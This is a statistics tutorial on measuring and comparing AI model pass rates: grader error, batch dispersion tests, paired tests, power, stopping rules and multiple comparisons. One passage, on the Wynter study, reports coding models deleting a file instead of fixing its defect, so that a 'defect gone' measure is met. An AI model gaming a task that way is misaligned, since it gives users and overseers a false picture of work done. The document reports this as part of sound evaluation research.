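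Leaving out failed runs can also make a system look steadier than it is. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated an agent experiment with GPT-4.1 on five days and found that the average results of the successful runs were relatively stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation.

### A grader that repeats its errors

When the grader is a language model, some evaluators have it grade each answer several times. This averages out the randomness in its verdicts, but not a mistake it makes nearly every time.

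In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how much information repeated verdicts from the same model add. They asked seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether 250 answers that humans had already labelled agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. On the 150 answers from the easier test set, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, even among answers with the same human label. Ten verdicts therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.50, an unlimited number of verdicts would carry only as much as about two.

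To describe such data, they give each answer its own probability of acceptance, which they draw from a beta distribution. The number of acceptances k in N verdicts then has a beta-binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(N, k) · B(k + a, N − k + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a = ε(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Here ε is the average probability of acceptance and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on one answer. The mean is Nε, as for a binomial count, and the variance is Nε(1 − ε) times the usual design effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the distribution becomes binomial. The verdicts on one answer are still independent given that answer's own probability, so the mathematics is the same as for questions of unequal difficulty.

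Zhang and Martinez wanted to estimate the grader's error rates without human labels, so they modelled the counts with two such distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones, and estimated how many answers belong to each. In the version with binomial distributions, the 95% interval for the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers missed the value from the human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. Correlated verdicts tend to be unanimous, and fitting binomial distributions to unanimous verdicts gives an estimated error rate near zero.

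They also ran simulations with 250 answers and ten verdicts on each, in which the grader's two error rates added up to 0.25. The table shows how often each version's 95% interval contained that total.

| Correlation between verdicts | Binomial version | Beta-binomial version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

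At a correlation of 0.90, the binomial version underestimated the total error rate by about 0.22, whether each answer had three verdicts or twenty. The beta-binomial version is much better at moderate correlations, but it also fails when the verdicts are nearly always unanimous, because ten identical verdicts contain little more information than one. It also can't detect when a grader accepts wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Graders did this in seven of the 42 combinations, all with the reference answer withheld.

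Adding human labels helps more than collecting more verdicts. In the combinations where the grader favoured right answers, labelling 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027. Zhang and Martinez warn that this result somewhat overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled answers to have the right mix of correct and incorrect.

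For a pass rate, a grader's consistent mistakes mostly change p. In the simulations, 30% of the answers were correct, but the grader accepted 37.5% on average, regardless of the number of verdicts.

### Testing for uneven batches

If the runs are independent and share one p, batches should differ only as much as binomial counts do. The chi-squared dispersion test checks this. With G batches of n runs, X_g passes in batch g and an overall pass rate p̂, calculate

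Q = Σ (X_g − np̂)² / (np̂(1 − p̂)).

If the runs are independent and all have the same p, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages about G − 1. With ten batches, Q would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. In the sandbox example, nine batches have 90 passes each and one has none, so Q is 474.

Using the chi-squared distribution for Q also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor if the batches have few expected passes or failures. In that case, the evaluator can shuffle the results among the batches many times and count how often the shuffled Q is at least as large as the real one. This works because every arrangement is equally likely if the runs are independent and share one p.

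A very small Q can also be a sign that runs are not independent. Ten batches run with the same 100 seeds would have identical counts and a Q of zero, and a test that rejects only large values of Q would not detect this.

The test can easily miss moderate problems. Suppose p varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.9. The correct standard error is then 1.4 times the binomial one, but the test would detect this only about half the time with ten batches of 100 runs. An unremarkable Q is therefore weak evidence of independence. The test also detects a fault only if it affects some batches more than others. If one server in five is faulty and every batch uses all five equally, the batches will look alike, so it helps to group the same runs by server, hour and software version as well.

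A plot of the pass rate against time shows the order of the batches, which does not affect Q. If p falls steadily from 0.94 to 0.86 over the 1,000 runs, the dispersion test detects the fall about a third of the time, while a test for a straight-line trend detects it about two thirds of the time. But a trend test can miss a fault that comes and goes.

A study of GPT-4o shows why it helps to calculate the expected variation first. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of the model the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They found no steady drift but did find daily and weekly rhythms, which they estimate account for 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages and produce a swing of 14 points from peak to trough.

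Their published figures don't support swings that large. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent scores should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The reported power of the six rhythms and their 20% share imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. If real rhythms had produced a fifth of it, the variance would have been about 0.0082. They also tested almost 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four should have stood out by chance. Swings of a few points could still exist, but these data look much like independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

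### Run order, timing and faults that affect every run

An evaluator can take some precautions when designing the test. If the questions run in list order and the server slows down in the afternoon, the last questions will look harder than they are. Running them in random order keeps the slowdown from always affecting the end of the list, though runs from the same slow period remain correlated. An evaluator who submits all requests as one job, as Zhou and colleagues did for each model and prompt on LeetCode, can't control the order or check the results for drift over time.

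Spreading the runs over several days and servers reduces the number that any one fault can affect. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend evenly spaced runs over one or more whole weeks, and Anthropic recommends running coding benchmarks at several times and on several days. This takes little extra effort, so it is worth doing even if the evidence for a weekly rhythm is weak. However, the result is then an average over the whole period, so a change of model partway through can go unnoticed. Evaluators should therefore record the time, version and server of each run where the provider reveals them.

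Evaluators can also monitor the endpoint separately. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, then sends those prompts again at intervals. Even a tiny change in the model can change which token is more likely. A shift in the answers shows that something has changed, but evaluators have to rerun the benchmark to find out whether p has changed.

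None of these checks can reveal a fault that affects every run equally. The batches will agree, the plot will be flat, and the runs may be independent, but p will be wrong. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks from the evaluation group METR in which agents were told to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed no matter how many times or on how many days they were run. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) published corrections to 28 tasks, and several that no model had solved turned out to be solvable.

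Evaluators can find such faults by examining the task itself. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, confirming that it passes, and reading the records of failed runs. It also says that, for strong models, a task with no passes in 100 attempts is more often broken than too hard.

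## Testing whether two models' pass rates differ

A faulty task often lowers every model's score, so it matters less when the evaluator only wants to know which of two models is better. But a comparison involves two uncertain pass rates. Suppose model A passes a coding task in 45 of 50 runs and model B in 37 of 50. The difference is 16 percentage points, and the evaluator has to judge how often two equally good models would differ by at least that much.

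### The two-proportion z-test

The variances of independent estimates add, even when one estimate is subtracted from the other. With n_A and n_B runs, the difference between the pass rates therefore has variance

p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B.

Substituting the two observed pass rates gives the unpooled standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.74 × 0.26/50) = 0.0752. Under the null hypothesis, both models have the same p, and the best estimate of p is the pass rate across all 100 runs, 0.82. Using this for both models gives the pooled standard error, √(0.82 × 0.18 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.0768.

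The test statistic z is the difference divided by its standard error. It is 2.08 with the pooled error and 2.13 with the unpooled one, and the normal curve gives two-sided p-values of 0.037 and 0.033. The pooled error suits a test because the p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis that the two pass rates are equal. A confidence interval must allow for the pass rates to differ, so it uses the unpooled error, which gives 0.16 ± 0.147, or 0.013 to 0.307.

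### Why Fisher's exact test disagrees

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.066 for the same data, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. It takes the total of 18 failures as given and considers how they could be divided between the models. If the models are equally good, any 18 of the 100 runs are equally likely to be the failures, whatever p is. The probability that model A has k of them is

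C(50, k) · C(50, 18 − k) / C(100, 18).

Adding this up for k from 0 to 5 gives 0.033, and doubling it includes the equally uneven splits in the other direction.

Conditioning on the total removes the unknown p, but it also leaves few possible results. With 18 failures in all, moving one failure from B to A changes the gap between them by two, so the gap is always even. The observed split alone has a probability of 0.025, and the p-value includes all of it. To reach the 0.05 level, model A would need four or fewer of the 18 failures. Equally good models produce a split that uneven, in either direction, only 1.7% of the time, so the test is much stricter than its nominal level.

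| Method | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Pooled z-test | 0.037 |
| Pooled z-test with continuity correction | 0.068 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.066 |
| Fisher's test with mid-P value | 0.042 |
| Unconditional exact test | about 0.04 |

The normal curve is accurate here. If both models had p = 0.82, the pooled z would be at least this far from zero in 3.8% of experiments by exact binomial calculation, and the normal curve gives 3.7%. The continuity correction moves the z-test to the result of Fisher's test because the corrected z-test approximates the conditional distribution that Fisher's test uses, which has wide steps.

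An unconditional exact test does not fix the total number of failures. It calculates the probability of a z at least as extreme as the observed one for every p that the models might share, and reports the highest. This guarantees the error rate without Fisher's coarse steps, at the cost of a numerical search. For an interval, Robert Newcombe proposed in 1998 combining the Wilson limits of the two pass rates. With l and u for those limits, the interval for the difference runs from

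(p̂_A − p̂_B) − √((p̂_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p̂_B)²) to (p̂_A − p̂_B) + √((u_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − l_B)²).

The interval here is 0.008 to 0.307, which just excludes zero. P-values of 0.04 and 0.07 provide nearly the same evidence, but an evaluator who picks the test after seeing both can get whichever conclusion they prefer.

### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two models' separate confidence intervals overlap, as many readers do, can miss a significant difference. The Wilson intervals here are 0.786 to 0.957 for model A and 0.604 to 0.841 for model B. They overlap, but the difference is significant by both the z-test and Newcombe's interval.

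If each model's interval is its pass rate ± 1.96 standard errors, the two intervals don't overlap only when the pass rates differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). A test at the 0.05 level requires a smaller difference, 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), so requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict. When the standard errors are equal, it amounts to a test at the 0.006 level. Checking whether one model's pass rate lies outside the other's interval is too lenient, because it ignores the uncertainty in the first model's pass rate. With equal standard errors, this check would wrongly indicate a difference between two equally good models 17% of the time.

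### The Bayesian comparison

Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulations to two models with independent results, drawing each success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. With few questions, the normal interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than intended. Using a t-distribution quantile instead improved the coverage, but with the fewest questions the intervals were more than 1 wide, too wide to be useful. An interval based on Fisher's test was wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals with uniform priors had close to the intended coverage for every number of questions, but the simulation again drew the true values from those same priors.

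The posterior is Beta(46, 6) for model A and Beta(38, 14) for model B. The evaluator draws a few thousand pairs of values from these distributions, subtracts one value from the other in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The share of pairs in which A's value is higher, 98.0% here, estimates the probability that A is the better model.

Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham showing that the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test equals the posterior probability that the lower-scoring model is really better, under certain priors. Those priors put the higher-scoring model's pass rate near 0 and the other's near 1. The probability is 0.033 here, compared with 0.020 under uniform priors.

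### Two models on the same questions

All these methods assume that the two sets of results are independent. On a shared benchmark they usually are not, because a hard question tends to lower both models' scores. Let r be the correlation between the two models' scores on a question. The standard error of the difference is then

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B).

The evaluator can get the same standard error by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every question, then dividing the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions. If the two models have equal standard errors, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction r, the correlation between their scores. For related questions, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores.

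This gain applies when the target is the pass rate on new questions. On a fixed list of questions, only the runs are random, and the two models' runs are independent, so there is no covariance to subtract.

With one run per question, McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one model passed. Let b be the number that only A passed and c the number that only B passed. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to be in either group, so b is binomial with n = b + c and p = 1/2. The normal version of the test uses

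z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the scores of 45 and 37 came from the same 50 questions. Then b − c is 8, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the models disagree:

| Only A passed | Only B passed | Correlation | Paired standard error | Normal p-value | Exact p-value | Mid-P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
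| 12 | 4 | −0.05 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.049 |

A reader who has only the two overall scores can't tell these cases apart, so published results need to include scores for each question.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against the usual advice to use the exact version in small samples. They calculated the error rates without simulation for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success probability and association, with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's error rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The normal version's averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the cases, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-P version's stayed below 5% in every case, and the test needed hardly any more pairs than the normal version to detect a difference.

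They recommend never reporting the exact test or the normal version with a continuity correction. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers only those two tests, and uses the exact one below 25 disagreements and the corrected one above that. An evaluator who relies on it will miss some real differences but won't raise too many false alarms.

Pairing helps more when the models are more similar. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one run per question, the paired standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, as it would be with a correlation of 0.5. Most of the remaining variation typically came from randomness in the answers, which averaging over several runs reduces. On HumanEval's 164 questions, at a pass rate near 50%, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in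 an unpaired test. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired results. With few questions, every non-Bayesian interval they tried had coverage below the intended level. Their Bayesian model includes a success probability for each AI model and a correlation between the two AI models' results, and they fit it the same way as their model for grouped questions. They consider the simpler unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable alternative, though it is wider when the AI models' results are positively correlated.

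### Several runs of each question

When each model answers each question several times, the evaluator can replace McNemar's test with a sign-flip test. Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about new questions, so the sign-flip test first averages each model's results on each question and takes the difference between the two averages. If the models are interchangeable, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The evaluator therefore adds up the differences under every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

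Questions with no difference don't affect the p-value. If k questions differ and all favour the same model, only two of the 2^k combinations are as extreme as the data, so the p-value is 2/2^k. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.125 with four differing questions and 0.0625 with five, however many runs the evaluator adds. Reaching the 0.05 level takes at least six differing questions.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests (proposed code changes) and had three Claude models try to repair them, either alone or with findings from a commercial checker made by Wynter's company. Each model ran five times on each pull request in each setting. One part of the checker warns the model if it removes a file instead of fixing it. Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the code in all 125 runs with that warning and in 108 without it.

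Matching the runs one by one gives 17 pairs in which only the run with the warning succeeded, and none in which only the run without it did. McNemar's test would treat these as 17 independent results and give a p-value of 0.000015. But the sign-flip p-value was 0.12, because all 17 pairs came from four pull requests. The pairs are strong evidence that the warning helps on those four, but weak evidence about pull requests in general.

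Other comparisons in the study show the same problem. Wynter also recorded how often the defect was gone by any route, including deletion. On that measure, comparing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the checker to Fable 5.1 alone gave a p-value of 0.062 by pull request and below 0.001 by run. The same comparison for Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.27 and 0.029. Wynter uses the pull-request test as the main one and warns that the run-level test overstates significance. The checker raised the repair rate for every model, and each p-value was below 0.001 even by pull request, so this main effect doesn't depend on the choice of test.

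The bootstrap can also disagree with the sign-flip test. When pull requests were resampled, the interval for the deletion warning's benefit to Fable 5.1 was 2 to 27 points, which excludes zero. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a study of AI code reviewers. Rewording the task lowered the share of defects found by 14.8 points, with a bootstrap interval of 2.7 to 28.6, but a sign-flip test on whole problems gave a p-value of 0.0625. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when a few questions or problems produce the entire difference, so both results are best treated as inconclusive.

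### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size. Suppose the true success probabilities differ by δ and the difference between the observed pass rates has standard error SE. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 SE. The observed difference is approximately normal around δ, so it exceeds that threshold 80% of the time if δ is 0.84 SE above it. The requirement is therefore δ = 2.8 SE. With n independent runs per model, this gives

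n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ².

To detect a difference between pass rates of 80% and 85%, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 900 runs per model. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number.

With only 50 runs per model, the power is about 10%. The observed difference would have to be at least about 15 points to be significant, so any significant difference in the right direction would be at least three times the real one.

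For benchmarks, the calculation has to separate the choice of questions from the randomness of the runs. With m shared questions and R runs per model on each, the variance of the difference is

(ω² + w_A/R + w_B/R) / m,

where ω² is the variance between questions of the difference in the models' success probabilities, and w_A and w_B are the two models' average run-to-run variances. Suppose the run-to-run part makes up half of each model's total variance, and the two models' success probabilities on a question have a correlation of 0.8. Detecting 80% against 85% then takes these numbers of questions:

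| Runs per question and model | Different questions for each model | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 903 per model | 544 |
| 5 | 542 per model | 183 |
| 20 | 474 per model | 116 |
| Unlimited | 452 per model | 93 |

Pairing and repetition complement each other because each reduces a part of the variance that the other can't. But under these assumptions, a benchmark of 50 questions can't reliably detect a 5-point difference on new questions even with unlimited runs, because the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is 6.8 points. Ten runs of each question would be enough to detect a 5-point difference on those 50 questions alone.

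Miller derives the same formula and applies it to two models whose success probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference without run-to-run noise takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses ω² = 1/9, but a correlation of 0.5 gives ω² = 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so the correct number is 727.

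### Stopping when the result is significant

An evaluator who checks the results after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise too many false alarms, even if each test is correct on its own. Every check gives chance another opportunity. The statistician Stuart Pocock calculated the overall error rate for equally spaced checks of two equally good treatments. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, also gives the stricter threshold that brings the rate back to 5%:

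| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm at 0.05 | Corrected threshold for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Unlimited checks are certain to produce a false alarm eventually. Pocock's worked example uses a real trial with five checks. At the last check, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of 0.04. That would be significant in a trial with a single planned analysis, but it is above the corrected threshold of 0.0158.

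The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and test once. Evaluators who want to stop early can use a sequential test such as Pocock's, provided they set the maximum number of checks in advance. O'Brien–Fleming limits, a common alternative, require very strong evidence at the early checks and keep the final threshold close to 0.05. In simulations from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early check with these limits increased the maximum sample size by less than 4%. Both methods use the normal approximation at small tail probabilities, where it is least accurate, so the first check shouldn't come after only a few runs.

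Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 206 leaderboard models that process images and text. Stopping once the confidence interval reached ±2.5 points cut the evaluation cost by 80%. They did not correct for comparing many pairs of models, so their thresholds control the false-positive rate only for each comparison separately.

Stopping once the estimate reaches a chosen precision is safer than stopping once the difference is significant, because it doesn't favour either model. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends it for describing how well a model performs. The Wald interval is unsuitable for judging precision, though, because it has zero width when every attempt so far has passed, and the experiment would stop almost immediately.

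The same paper argues for Bayesian methods because the posterior depends only on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. This property doesn't control the false alarm rate. With uniform priors and moderately large samples, a 97.5% posterior probability that one model is better corresponds closely to a two-sided p-value of 0.05. An evaluator who checks up to five times and stops when this probability reaches 97.5% for either model will therefore declare a winner between two equal models about 14% of the time.

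With e-values, an evaluator can check the results any number of times without planning the checks in advance. An e-value is a running score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For two models on the same questions, the evaluator could start at 1, multiply the score by 1.5 whenever only A passes and halve it whenever only B passes. After nine questions that only A passes and one that only B passes, the e-value is 19.2, just short of the threshold of 20, while McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.021. Being able to stop at any time therefore means somewhat less power to detect a difference. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which the evaluator also chooses new test cases based on earlier results.

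### Testing many models or prompts

Someone who compares 20 prompt changes that have no effect with the original prompt, using independent tests at the 0.05 level, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction, used in the earlier example of 25 tasks, addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies it to four preregistered paired tests. It also labels results for models added later as exploratory, so readers know which findings the original plan covers.

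Bonferroni becomes very strict for a large leaderboard, since 16 models already make 120 pairs. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and counts every result up to that point as significant. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies it to McNemar tests between all pairs of models, and most of the differences remain significant.

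Neither correction removes the upward bias in the winner's score. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts that all have p = 0.8, with 50 independent runs of each, the highest score will average about 90%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranked the models on it and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all 500 tasks. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the bias on the full benchmark.

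The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that selection inflated this by 0.9 points. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the benchmark.

The correction was tested by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator choosing among prompts can avoid the bias altogether by rerunning the best-scoring prompt on new questions and reporting only the new score.
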